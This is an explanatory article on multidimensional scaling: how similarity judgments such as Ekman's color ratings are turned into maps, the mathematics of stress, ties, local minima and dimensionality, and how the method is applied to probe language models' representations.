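# Inferring an AI system's world model from similarity judgments with psychological scaling methods

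## What can similarity judgments tell us about what a mind represents?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of statistical methods that turn a table of similarities into a map. An investigator picks a set of items, such as colors or animals, and asks a judge how alike the items in each pair are. The answers go into a similarity matrix, a table with a value for every pair. If the values are reversed so that high numbers mean unlike, the table is a dissimilarity matrix. A computer program then places each item as a point, usually on a plane, so that the distances between points reflect the dissimilarities and items the judge found similar lie close together. Statisticians call the resulting set of coordinates a configuration.

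Psychologists developed these methods to study how people organize concepts mentally, which nobody can observe directly. In the 2020s, researchers began asking language models the same questions and drawing maps from the replies. Both uses rest on the same inference. If someone judges orange to be more like red than like blue, then something inside that person differs across the three colors, and differs less between orange and red than between orange and blue. A single judgment is weak evidence about what that something is. A hundred judgments over the same few items are much stronger evidence, because most conceivable sets of a hundred numbers would not fit any simple arrangement of points. When a simple arrangement does fit, the obvious candidate explanation is the way the judge organizes the items internally.

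### Ekman's colors

The standard example comes from the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman, who in 1954 published similarity ratings of 14 colors ranging from violet, at a wavelength of 434 nanometers, to red, at 674. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, 31 people rated each of the 91 possible pairs on a five-point scale from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). *Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and van de Velden, 2004) lists all 91 averages as dissimilarities, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

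| Compared with (nm) | 445 | 465 | 472 | 490 | 504 | 537 | 555 | 584 | 600 | 610 | 628 | 651 | 674 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity from violet (434 nm) | .14 | .58 | .58 | .82 | .94 | .93 | .96 | .98 | .93 | .91 | .88 | .87 | .84 |

The ratings of how different each color looks from violet rise up to yellow, at 584 nanometers, roughly as they would if people judged colors by wavelength, and then fall. Red, at 674 nanometers, is the furthest from violet in wavelength, yet the raters found it less different from violet than yellow or orange were. Points arranged along a straight line in spectral order can't reproduce this pattern, because the two ends of a line are always the furthest apart. Bending the line so that its ends approach each other makes the distances match the ratings.

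In two dimensions, scaling places the 14 points in a circle in spectral order, with a gap between red and violet where the purples, which no single wavelength produces, would go. Groenen and van de Velden drew their first map from the sizes of the dissimilarities. Roger Shepard's *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) described a computer program that needs only the rank order of the dissimilarities: which pair is most alike, which comes next, and so on. This method, now called nonmetric scaling, recovered the color circle from Ekman's ratings, and Groenen and van de Velden found that an order-based solution fits these data better than their first map. Neither program received the wavelengths or any indication that hue might be circular.

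A ring by itself would be poor evidence. Hughes and Lowe showed in *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling* that one way of scoring the fit, which compares squared distances, produces a ring from high-dimensional data with no structure. But such an artifact would not put the colors in the right order. Fourteen items can be arranged around a circle in about three billion orders (ignoring direction and starting point), and Ekman's colors appear in the order of the spectrum. Rotating, flipping or shifting the map leaves every distance unchanged, so only the relative positions carry information.

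The color circle reflects how the raters perceive color. Wavelength is a straight scale, and its two ends join only when people compare how the colors look.

Scaling can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in the raw numbers. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) uses a 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of signals and judged whether they were the same. A map of the 36 signals, based on how often listeners confused them, arranges them by length in one direction and by their mixture of dots and dashes in another.

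### How literally to take the map

The method developed around questions like Ekman's. In 1938 the American psychometrician Marion Richardson scaled similarities among colors into two dimensions, and in the same year Gale Young and Alston Householder worked out how to recover coordinates from a table of distances. In the 1950s Warren Torgerson turned this into a practical procedure that treats ratings as if they were measured distances. Shepard, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, dropped that assumption in 1962. His colleague Joseph Kruskal improved the method in 1964 by defining stress, a measure of how badly the distances in a configuration violate the order of the dissimilarities, and writing a program to minimize it. Davison, in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*, dates frequent use of MDS in psychology from Shepard's and Kruskal's papers.

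Early users took the maps quite literally. As Groenen and Borg reconstruct their view, a person compares two things by representing each as a point in a "psychological space" whose axes are attributes, finding the difference on each attribute, and adding up the differences. Scaling would then work backwards from the person's judgments to recover the space.

That reading is less widely accepted now. Groenen and Borg, who have worked on MDS since the 1970s, think its major role as a psychological model is over; most people now use it to visualize tables. Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, complain that researchers routinely build geometrical spaces from similarity but almost never test whether similarity supports the geometry. Both points apply to the step from the ratings to a space inside the head, not to Ekman's circle as a finding about the ratings.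 The ratings still support the more modest claim that whatever happens inside the raters makes them judge violet as more similar to red than to yellow. Any theory of color vision must account for that.

### Second-order isomorphism

A person can think about violet without anything in the brain being violet. This counts against an old theory that a mental representation resembles its object, as a picture does. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed instead that the relations among representations correspond to the relations among their objects. They called this second-order isomorphism ("isomorphism" means sameness of structure). On their account, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

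Let $D(a,b)$ be how different objects $a$ and $b$ are in the world, and $R(a,b)$ how different their representations are. Strict second-order isomorphism requires that whenever $D(a,b) < D(c,d)$, also $R(a,b) < R(c,d)$. This condition doesn't compare an object with its own representation. A weaker version would preserve only each object's nearest neighbor, which is enough for sorting objects into kinds but not for recovering how all the objects are arranged relative to one another.

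Shepard and Chipman tested the idea by asking people to judge how similar American states are in shape, both from outline drawings and from the names alone. *Pictorial representations in adults and children* (Barbara Tversky, 1979) reports that the two sets of judgments closely resembled each other. The names don't describe the shapes, so people judging from names must have drawn on something in memory that preserved the relations among the shapes. The result does not show what form that memory took, since a stored picture would explain it and a stored list of facts, such as "Colorado has four straight sides", might too.

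*A Semantic Space of Color Names* reports an experiment in which three Russian subjects learned 20 invented three-letter names for 20 colors, then rated the differences between the colors while seeing only the names. After a little training, scaling the ratings produced four clusters: violets, blues, greens, and a group running from yellow to red. After more training, it produced the full circle of hues. The sample was tiny, but names that were initially related only by their spelling ended up arranged like the colors.

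*Renewing the respect for similarity* follows Shepard in judging perceptual representations by what it calls veridicality, the degree to which they preserve the qualities of objects, including the similarities among them. It also argues that an inner copy of an object only postpones the problem of making sense of the object, since something would still have to make sense of the copy. According to *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, Shepard meant the match between relations among objects and relations among their representations to explain how an agent succeeds at a task, such as judging whether two objects seen from different angles have the same shape.

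### Putting the questions to a language model

Unlike the Russian subjects, a language model trained only on text has not seen the colors it rates. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numerical connections, which its developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. They usually train it further to give helpful and acceptable answers, and many recent models also take in images.

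In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose studying these models with the tools of cognitive science, including similarity judgments combined with MDS. The procedure is almost the same as with people. The researcher asks the model how similar two colors are, repeats the question for every pair, and applies MDS to the resulting matrix. Ku and colleagues organize their proposal around the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr described in 1982: the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. They place similarity judgments at the middle level, as evidence about representations, and cite early results in which judgments from models trained largely on text yielded a color wheel.

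Much of the appeal of similarity judgments is that collecting them requires only a model's answers. The companies behind many leading models do not release the weights (the strengths of the network's connections) or the training data, so outsiders can only send questions and read answers. Ku and colleagues compare this to the position of psychologists before they had the instruments of modern neuroscience. Researchers can also put the same similarity questions to a closed model, an open one and a group of people, and compare their answers. The questions deliberately leave open in which respects two things should be compared, because the respects a judge uses are part of what the researcher wants to find out.

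### Answers and hidden states

When a model's weights are public, researchers can measure its internal computations as well as its answers. As the network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists, called hidden states, are how the network represents its input at that layer. The network uses the final layer's hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token, and generates its answer one token at a time from those probabilities.

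A researcher can therefore build a behavioral map from similarity ratings that the model gives in its answers, or an internal map from computed distances between the hidden states recorded while the network processes each item. Psychologists have long made the same distinction for human data. Davison calls proximities "direct" when subjects respond to pairs of items and "derived" when the researcher computes them from other measurements.

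The two maps can differ. A hidden state for the word "violet" also reflects its grammar and its place in the sentence, most of which is irrelevant to a question about color. An answer is text, and language models produce common text more easily than rare text. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Similarity ratings are also numbers, so the same bias could distort a similarity matrix.

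Further training can also shape what a model answers. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it replied cautiously and advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to match words with names, it often paired "Julia" with home, parent and wedding, and "Ben" with office, management and salary. Ku and colleagues read this as evidence that indirect questions expose associations that training had taught the model to conceal. That may be right, but neither set of answers measures a hidden state. A safer conclusion is that a model's replies depend on how one asks, so scaling could produce different maps of the same items if the model is asked about them in different ways.

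### Organization, accuracy and belief

Researchers use the phrase "world model" in several ways. For these maps, the relevant sense is internal structure that mirrors relations among things in the world and that the system uses to produce its outputs. Shepard and Chipman called this mirroring second-order isomorphism. Whether the system uses the structure is a separate, causal question that an internal map cannot answer. Ku and colleagues list several structures that researchers have found in the activations of language models, including layouts of space and time, circular patterns for cyclical data and the state of play in board games. They caution that finding such a pattern does not show that the network relies on it. To show that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes too.

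A behavioral map is built from a model's outputs, so whatever produced the map certainly affected those outputs, but many different mechanisms could give the same ratings. For example, if a model had memorized Ekman's 91 similarity ratings, scaling its answers would produce a perfect color circle.

Scaling most directly shows how a model organizes a domain. Judging whether that organization is accurate requires an outside standard, and the answer can depend on which standard is used. If a model's similarity judgments reproduce Ekman's color circle, they match how colors look to people but not the physical order of wavelengths, which would put the colors along a straight line.

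Beliefs are even harder to infer from similarity ratings. To believe something is to take a proposition to be true, such as that violet light has a shorter wavelength than red light, and a similarity rating does not express a proposition. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer about beliefs from the ratings. Most people who rate whales as very similar to sharks know that whales are mammals, and they may be thinking of fins and open water. Someone who thought whales were fish could give exactly the same ratings.

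## How does nonmetric scaling turn a ranking of similarities into a map?

### Classical scaling

Torgerson's procedure from the 1950s, now usually called classical scaling, treats the dissimilarities as distances and calculates where the points must lie to be that far apart.

Distances don't mention positions, so the first step converts them into numbers that do. Write $\delta_{ij}$ for the dissimilarity between items $i$ and $j$. The program squares every entry of the dissimilarity matrix. From each squared entry it subtracts the mean of the entry's row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table and multiplies by minus one half:

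$$b_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\delta_{ij}^2 - \text{row mean}_i - \text{column mean}_j + \text{grand mean}\right)$$

Statisticians call this double-centering. If the dissimilarities are true distances, $b_{ij}$ is the inner product of the positions of $i$ and $j$, measured from the center of the configuration. On a line, that is just the product of their coordinates. For example, four points at 0, 1, 3 and 4 have their center at 2, so their coordinates relative to it are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The squared distance between the first two is 1, the means of their rows are 6.5 and 3.5, and the grand mean is 5. Double-centering gives −½(1 − 6.5 − 3.5 + 5) = 2, which equals (−2) × (−1).

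The program then breaks the new table down into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per item, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. Multiplying an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the items' coordinates along one axis of the map. In the example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 10, and the coordinates along its axis are −2, −1, 1 and 2. For a two-dimensional map, the program keeps only the two largest eigenvalues.

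This calculation is quick and exact when the input consists of distances. Suppose instead that an investigator knows only how a judge ranked the six pairs of four items, A to D. From most to least similar, the order is AB, BC, CD, AC, BD, AD. If the investigator numbers the pairs from 1 to 6 and uses those numbers as distances, A is 4 away from C, but the route through B is only 1 + 2 = 3. No points in any space can be arranged like that, because a detour is never shorter than the direct path (the triangle inequality). The calculation then produces eigenvalues of about 21.6, 2.6, 0 and −1.4, and the negative one has no real square root from which to compute coordinates.

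Classical scaling discards negative eigenvalues and still produces a map. According to *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited* (2021), any dissimilarity matrix can be fitted with at least a one-dimensional configuration, so getting a map is no evidence that the numbers were distances. In *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021) found that with input far from Euclidean, the fit first improved and then got worse as dimensions were added. They explained this by splitting the method's error into parts that depend on the discarded eigenvalues. One part is the sum of their squares, which shrinks with every added dimension. Another contains the square of their sum, in which positive and negative eigenvalues offset each other. Each added dimension removes a positive eigenvalue from the discarded set, until only negative ones remain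 and nothing offsets them.

Another weakness of treating similarity ratings as distances is that one person's 2 on a seven-point scale may be another person's 4, as Ellenberg and Jain (2019) note in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*. They expect more consistent answers when people are asked which of two pairs is more similar. A ranking also stays the same however the scale is stretched, as long as larger numbers stay larger.

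### Fitting distances to a ranking

Kruskal's 1964 procedure starts with a ranking, a number of dimensions chosen in advance, and an initial configuration of points, which may be random or come from classical scaling. It measures the distances between the points, checks how badly they violate the ranking, and shifts the points to reduce the violation. It repeats these steps until further shifts no longer reduce the violation.

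As an example of one round, we place the four items A, B, C and D on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and list the distances between them in the order of the judge's ranking. The distances should increase from left to right.

| | AB | BC | CD | AC | BD | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the map | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Disparity | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

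BC and CD are out of order, since the judge found B and C more alike than C and D, but the map puts B and C further apart. To measure how serious this is, the program finds the numbers that are as close as possible to the distances while never decreasing along the ranking. This step is called monotone regression, and the fitted values, shown in the second row, are called disparities. The usual method scans the list from left to right. Wherever a value is smaller than the one before it, the program replaces both with their mean, and if that mean is smaller than the value before it, the program pools that value in as well. Here 2 and 1 both become 1.5, and the other values stay the same. AC and BD are equally long on the map even though the judge ranked one above the other, but they incur no penalty because only a decrease is penalized.

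Stress measures the gap between distances and disparities. With $d_{ij}$ for the distances and $\hat d_{ij}$ for the disparities, Kruskal's usual version, Stress-1, is

$$\text{Stress-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

The squared differences add up to 0.5 and the squared distances to 40, so Stress-1 is $\sqrt{0.5/40}$, or about 0.11. The denominator is there because otherwise a program could always lower the stress by shrinking the whole map. (Whether 0.11 is low enough depends on the number of items and dimensions.)

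Kruskal's program then calculated how quickly stress would change as each coordinate changed, and moved all the points in the direction of steepest descent. In the example, C is too far from B and too close to D, so it should move left. With the points at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.5, the six distances are 1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.5. Because they increase all the way, the disparities equal the distances and stress is zero.

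The judge supplied only the order of the six pairs. The numbers that the map approximates, the disparities, came from the map itself.

### The Shepard diagram

A single stress value doesn't show which pairs fit badly or how. The standard plot for this is the Shepard diagram, which has one dot per pair, with the judge's dissimilarity on the horizontal axis and the distance on the map on the vertical axis. A line is drawn through the disparities. In nonmetric scaling this line is a staircase that never descends, and the vertical gap between a dot and the staircase is that pair's error. For the first map of the four items, the dot for BC lies half a unit above a flat step at 1.5, and the dot for CD lies half a unit below it.

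The diagram shows why Ekman's colors fit better when a program uses only the order of the dissimilarities. When Groenen and van de Velden required distances to be proportional to dissimilarities, the errors for similar colors all had one sign and the errors for dissimilar colors had the other. Random errors would have had mixed signs, so this pattern means that the relation between ratings and distances is curved. The staircase fitted in nonmetric scaling can follow that curve.

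A staircase can also fit noise in the data. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, scaled the same correlations among eight intelligence-test items under three rules. Stress-1 was 0.227 when distances had to be proportional to dissimilarities, 0.080 when any straight-line relation was allowed, and 0.015 when only the order of the dissimilarities was used. Much of the drop from 0.080 to 0.015 may come from the staircase's greater flexibility, since it had only 28 dissimilarities to fit.

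### Stress majorization

Most current programs replace Kruskal's descent with SMACOF (Stress Majorization of a Complicated Function), which Jan de Leeuw introduced in 1977. If each possible arrangement of the points is a location on a hilly landscape and stress is the height there, SMACOF constructs a smooth bowl that touches the landscape at the current arrangement and lies on or above it everywhere else. The bottom of the bowl is easy to find, and moving the points to that arrangement never increases stress, because the landscape there can't be higher than the bowl. The program then fits a new bowl at the new arrangement.

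When all pairs are weighted equally, the step moves each item $i$ to the average of its old position and one target position for each other item. Each target lies in $i$'s current direction from the other item, at a distance equal to the pair's disparity. In the example, C is at 3. Its disparity with A is 3, which gives a target of 3. Its disparities with B and D are both 1.5, and each gives a target of 2.5. The average of 3, 2.5, 2.5 and the old position 3 is 2.75. Doing this for all four items gives the second line below.

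| | A | B | C | D | Stress-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.112 |
| After one step | 0 | 1.125 | 2.75 | 4.125 | 0.028 |
| After two steps | 0 | 1.156 | 2.688 | 4.156 | 0.007 |

Between steps the program runs the monotone regression again, because the distances have changed. Real programs also rescale the disparities each time, which affects only the size of the map. In this example, each step cuts stress to about a quarter of its previous value, so stress approaches zero but never reaches it, and the program needs a stopping rule. The version that de Leeuw (2025) describes in *Yet Another Smacof* stops when stress changes by less than one part in ten billion, or after a thousand steps.

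The points are converging on a map in which BC and CD are both exactly 1.5. This map satisfies the ranking only because the rule allows equal distances. Stress is zero there, so the algorithm moves the points no further. The map with points at 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.5 is different but also has zero stress.

### Ties

Judges often give several pairs the same rating. If one person rates Ekman's 91 pairs on a five-point scale, at least 19% of the comparisons between pairs must be ties. Averaging over 31 people broke many of these ties, but de Leeuw counts only 47 distinct values among the 91 averages.

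Under the primary approach to ties, the program treats a tie as a lack of information and lets the tied pairs have different distances, in whatever order fits best. Under the secondary approach, it treats a tie as evidence that the pairs are equally similar and requires them to have equal disparities. The tertiary approach requires only that the average disparity of each group of tied pairs be in the right order.

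If the judge had rated BC and CD as equally similar, the first map (BC at 2, CD at 1) would have zero stress under the primary approach. Under the secondary approach, both disparities would still be 1.5 and stress would still be 0.11.

With real data, the treatment of ties matters less than this, except under the tertiary approach. Converted to Stress-1, de Leeuw's results for Ekman's colors are 0.023 when ties may break and 0.032 when they may not, against 0.13 for a map fitted to the sizes of the dissimilarities. For the Morse code signals, with 630 pairs and only 68 distinct values, the corresponding results are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.30. The tertiary approach brought stress almost to zero for both data sets, but the Shepard diagrams show many individual pairs out of order, with only the averages of the tied groups in the right order. A reader could easily mistake a stress of 0.001 from such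 an analysis for an extraordinary fit.

### Local minima

SMACOF only makes changes that reduce stress, so it can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the best map. At such a minimum, every small change to the map increases stress, although a large change would reduce it.

Four items are enough to produce a local minimum. If the starting map has B and C swapped, the order on the line is A, C, B, D, with each item one unit from the next. Taken in the order of the ranking, the distances are 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 3. Monotone regression pools the first five into their mean, 1.4, and Stress-1 is 0.24. SMACOF then improves the spacing, but stress levels off at about 0.22. To lower it further, B and C would have to change places, which on a line means passing through each other. Some maps with B and C in the correct order have zero stress, but SMACOF never reaches them from this start.

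On a plane, C could go around B. *Convergence of SMACOF* (2024) makes the general point that, for fixed dissimilarities, adding a dimension turns a local minimum into a saddle point, from which some move always improves the fit. This is one reason maps on a line are so much harder to fit than maps on a plane. *Global Minima by Penalized Full-dimensional Scaling* (2024) uses the same idea in a method that starts with as many dimensions as the items could need, where fixed dissimilarities have only one minimum, and gradually shrinks the surplus dimensions to zero.

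The program can also get stuck in a local minimum when fitting a two-dimensional map. Groenen and van de Velden report that experiments with fixed dissimilarities in two or three dimensions found from a few to several thousand local minima, depending on the data. Using only ranks reduces the number. They advise running the program from about 100 random starting configurations and keeping the result with the lowest stress. If most runs end in the same map, the problem is mild.

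One good starting configuration can do nearly as well as many random ones. Mair and colleagues scaled similarity ratings of 12 countries from a classical-scaling start and got a stress of 0.2185, while the best of 100 random starts reached 0.2178. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Works Really Well for Stress Minimization* (2020), which uses stress to draw networks, reports that SMACOF did significantly worse from random starts than from classical scaling. Software defaults are therefore worth checking. *MDS* in the Python library scikit-learn now uses one start by default, where it earlier used four and kept the best. Its nonmetric mode also treats a dissimilarity of zero as missing, so if a judge rates two different items as identical, the program ignores the rating and may place them anywhere.

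A researcher need not choose the map with the lowest stress. Mair and colleagues describe collecting the maps from many starts, grouping those that are essentially the same, and choosing the easiest to interpret among those with acceptable stress. This strategy is sensible for exploring data but risky for testing whether a language model organizes colors in a circle, because the map that is easiest to interpret will tend to be the one the researcher expected.

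### Why many ranks fix the map

The judge's ranking of the four items fixes their order on a line but leaves most of their spacing undetermined. The positions 0, 1, 2.2, 3.5 fit the ranking, as do 0, 1.17, 2.67, 4.17 (with a tie) and 0, 1, 6, 11.9, where B is very close to A. On a line, the ranking requires only that the distances satisfy AB < BC < CD < AC. B can therefore be anywhere in the first third of the way from A to D, and C anywhere between halfway and two thirds of the way, though the position of each limits the position of the other.

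Adding items to the ranking constrains each point's position more tightly. If item $i$ is more like $j$ than like $k$, then on a flat map $i$ must lie on $j$'s side of the line midway between $j$ and $k$. The number of such constraints grows much faster than the number of points. Ekman's 14 colors have 28 coordinates on a plane, while ranking their 91 pairs settles 4,095 comparisons between pairs. These comparisons overlap heavily (if AB < BC and BC < CD, then AB < CD adds nothing), and an inequality can't determine an exact value as an equation can. But together they still confine each point to a small region. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (2016) gives a similar count: the number of distances among $n$ points grows with the square of $n$, while the number of quantities needed to specify them grows only in proportion to $n$.

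Shepard gave the first general argument in 1966, by imagining that the items fill the whole space. If two maps agree on every comparison, then items equally far from a given item on one map must be equally far from it on the other, so going from the first map to the second turns circles into circles (or spheres into spheres). Apart from transformations that only move or resize the map, the only ones that could do this are inversions, which turn space inside out around a center. But an inversion would put concentric circles in the wrong order, so the two maps must have the same shape.

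Real studies have a finite number of items, a case mathematicians settled only recently. Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved in 2014 that as items fill a region more densely, the full ranking of their distances determines the configuration in the limit. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended this to judgments that compare only pairs with an item in common ("is A closer to B or to C?"). He also showed that with the full ranking, the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between items. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, weakened the conditions further by showing that the items need only fill up some part of the space.

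Ellenberg and Jain tested how quickly the error in the map shrinks as items are added. They scattered between 10 and 45 points at random in spaces of one to five dimensions, recorded only which of two points was closer to a third, and had a program reconstruct the points' positions from those comparisons. They did this for 100 sets of points of each kind, made ten reconstructions of each set, and kept the worst. In every dimension, the largest error fell roughly as the inverse square of the number of points, or a little faster, so going from 10 items to 40 would reduce it by a factor of about 16 or more. They call this "very modest evidence" for the exact rate, partly because their program might have missed maps that fit equally well but lie far from the original.

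These results assume that the items are points in a space with the chosen number of dimensions, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Neither assumption is safe for people or language models. The theorems also require the items to fill an area or volume, which colors on a circle do not. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) raises the same problem for points on a sphere and addresses uniqueness for them separately. The order of the colors on Ekman's circle is still clear from the data, but their precise spacing has less theoretical support.

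### What a ranking never determines

Like classical scaling, a ranking doesn't determine the map's rotation, reflection or position, however many items there are. It also doesn't determine the map's size, which classical scaling gets from the dissimilarities. Enlarging a map changes neither the order of its distances nor its stress, because doubling every coordinate multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Stress-1 squared by four.

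By convention, programs usually center the map at zero and rotate it so that the points spread out most along the first axis. The horizontal axis of a published map is therefore no more meaningful than any other direction. If the items vary along an attribute such as brightness, the corresponding direction may run diagonally, and the investigator has to look for it.

Two judges' maps of the same items can look quite different even when they are identical in everything the data determine. Before comparing the maps, researchers rotate, reflect, shift and rescale one to match the other as closely as possible, a procedure called Procrustes alignment. They can then attribute the remaining differences to the judges, to noise, or to the fact that rankings don't fix the items' exact positions.

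### Degenerate solutions

A map can fit a ranking perfectly and still be worthless. Suppose a judge compares three colors and three animals, and ranks all six pairs within the groups as more similar than any of the nine pairs between them. A map can place all three colors at one point and all three animals at another, one unit away. The first six distances are then 0 and the last nine are 1. The distances never decrease down the ranking, so stress is exactly zero.

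The map no longer shows anything the judge said about the colors. If the judge found red more like orange than like blue, that information is lost, because all three are in the same place. The map still doesn't violate the ranking, since equal distances are allowed. Statisticians call such a solution degenerate. In practice the groups often collapse only partly, into tight clumps with stress close to zero.

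Maps with the proper structure inside each group may also have zero stress, but the stress formula doesn't favor them. Even in those maps, the distance between the groups is arbitrary. Ellenberg and Jain give the example of a set of words that is half colors and half animals. Moving the two halves any distance further apart doesn't change which of two words is closer to a third. They see this as a sign that a single space was the wrong model for such items, and they doubt that anyone should want a method to calculate how many times further "red" is from "bird" than from "blue".

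Collapse is common in unfolding, a relative of MDS that places people and the things they like on a single map. The data contain only each person's preferences among the objects, so nothing directly constrains the distances between people or between objects. Busing (2010), in *Advances in multidimensional unfolding*, writes that unfolding methods suffer from degeneracy "in almost all circumstances". The solutions fit the data perfectly but are trivial, with every person about equally far from every object.

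A ranking can also fail when a judge finds all the items about equally dissimilar. Groenen and van de Velden explain that scaling still produces a regular pattern in this case: evenly spaced points on a line in one dimension, concentric circles in two, and the surface of a sphere in three. Any two items can then swap places without raising the stress.

Both problems are visible in the Shepard diagram. For the colors and animals, the staircase has two steps, one at zero and one far above it, so all the finer distinctions are lost. If the dissimilarities are nearly equal, the disparities lie in a narrow band well above zero. A map with almost no stress and a staircase of two or three steps has probably collapsed.

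The remedy is to use the sizes of the dissimilarities as well as their ranks. A program can require a straight line or a smooth curve in the Shepard diagram instead of a staircase. PRIMER-e, a company whose software ecologists use to compare community samples, recommends a smaller change. Its program can combine 95% nonmetric stress with 5% metric stress, which compares distances with the dissimilarities themselves. The ranks still shape each group, while the small metric share determines how far apart the groups lie. The investigator can also scale each group separately, which loses the distance between groups but keeps all the judgments about items within each one.

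## How many dimensions should the map have, and how low should the stress be?

The investigator must choose the number of dimensions in the map before running the scaling program. Lower stress alone does not justify adding dimensions, because extra dimensions lower stress whether or not they correspond to anything in the judgments.

### Why every ranking fits in enough dimensions

A map on a line is also a map on a plane, one where every point has zero as its second coordinate. The best map on a plane therefore never has more stress than the best map on a line, and the same is true of each further dimension. (If a program reports a rise, it has got stuck in a local minimum.)

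With enough dimensions, stress reaches zero. *Some Boundary Conditions for a Monotone Analysis of Symmetric Matrices* (Lingoes, 1971) gives a simplified proof of Louis Guttman's theorem that $n-2$ dimensions are enough to reproduce any ranking of the pairs among $n$ items. Fourteen colors therefore always fit perfectly in twelve dimensions, even if the judge answered at random.

The four items A to D show why. With the ranks 1 to 6 as distances, their eigenvalues were about 21.6, 2.6, 0 and −1.4. Adding a constant to every squared dissimilarity raises each eigenvalue by half that constant, except for one zero that centering always produces. Adding about 2.8 changes the eigenvalues to about 23, 4, 0 and 0. The new dissimilarities are true distances because no eigenvalue is negative, and the points fit on a plane because only two eigenvalues are positive. The ranking doesn't change, since every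 squared dissimilarity increased by the same amount. With $n$ items, centering produces one zero and the right constant raises the smallest remaining eigenvalue to zero, which leaves at most $n-2$ dimensions.

*Monotone Maps, Sphericity and Bounded Second Eigenvalue* uses the related idea that if all the items start equally far apart, tiny changes to the distances can put the pairs in any order. A perfect fit of this kind is hardly informative, since the distances are all nearly the same.

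Each added dimension gives the map more coordinates to fit to the same data, so it soon stops being a summary. Ten items form 45 pairs. On a plane they have 20 coordinates, but three of these only set the map's position and rotation, which leaves 17 that can adapt to the data. Three dimensions leave 24. Eight dimensions leave 44, almost one for every pair, and can fit any ranking of the pairs by similarity.

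Researchers have rules of thumb for how many items a map needs for a given number of dimensions. Spence recommends at least six items per dimension in *Monte Carlo Simulation Studies*, a review of experiments with artificial data, because with fewer items very different maps can fit the same ranking. Felix, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) used a more lenient rule in *Learning Effects in Concept Association*: four items per dimension, plus one extra. They had high school students rate how closely nine concepts from acoustics were related, which is enough concepts for two dimensions by their rule, but Spence's rule would require at least twelve.

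### Kruskal's labels

In 1964 Kruskal labelled a stress of 0.20 poor, 0.10 fair, 0.05 good, 0.025 excellent and 0 perfect. He based these labels on his experience with real and artificial data, but some later users treated them as rules. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/mds/stress*, a help page for researchers, labels a stress of 0.20 or more "not worth doing".

In *The trouble with stress*, the ecologists Dexter, Rollwagen-Bollens and Bollens (2018) describe adding a third dimension to a map of plankton samples because its stress in two dimensions was above 0.2, which reviewers of their earlier papers had treated as a strict limit. The third dimension made the map little or no easier to interpret, and in many ways it obscured the main trends. Researchers accept much higher stress in concept mapping, where people sort statements into piles. *Perceptions of Therapeutic Intervention in Suicide Crisis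 Counseling in Experienced Korean Counselors* cites 0.205 to 0.365 as the adequate range and accepts a map with a stress of 0.31.

No fixed cutoff can work for every study, because stress depends on how many items there are. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, reports what happens when a program scales random numbers instead of judgments. These are the results of nonmetric scaling on a plane, from 1,000 sets of random numbers for each number of items:

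| Number of items | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stress | 0.060 | 0.190 | 0.260 | 0.298 | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.396 |
| Lowest 5% are below | 0.003 | 0.153 | 0.237 | 0.283 | 0.330 | 0.367 | 0.394 |

Six items with no structure typically have a stress between "fair" and "good", and one such set in twenty looks almost perfect. With 100 items, a stress of 0.30 would be far better than chance, even though it is well above the level labeled "poor".

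Stress also depends on the number of dimensions. Dexter and colleagues drew subsets of 5 to 100 from their 103 monthly plankton samples and scaled each subset in two, three and four dimensions. Stress rose steeply up to about 20 samples and leveled off at 30 to 40, and each added dimension lowered stress at every subset size. Simulated data showed the same pattern. The treatment of ties also affects stress, and programs have different defaults. The R package vegan lets ties break, while most versions of PC-ORD, a program popular with ecologists, do not. A language model that answers on a seven-point scale will produce many ties, so a stress value from such a study means little unless the researchers say how they treated ties.

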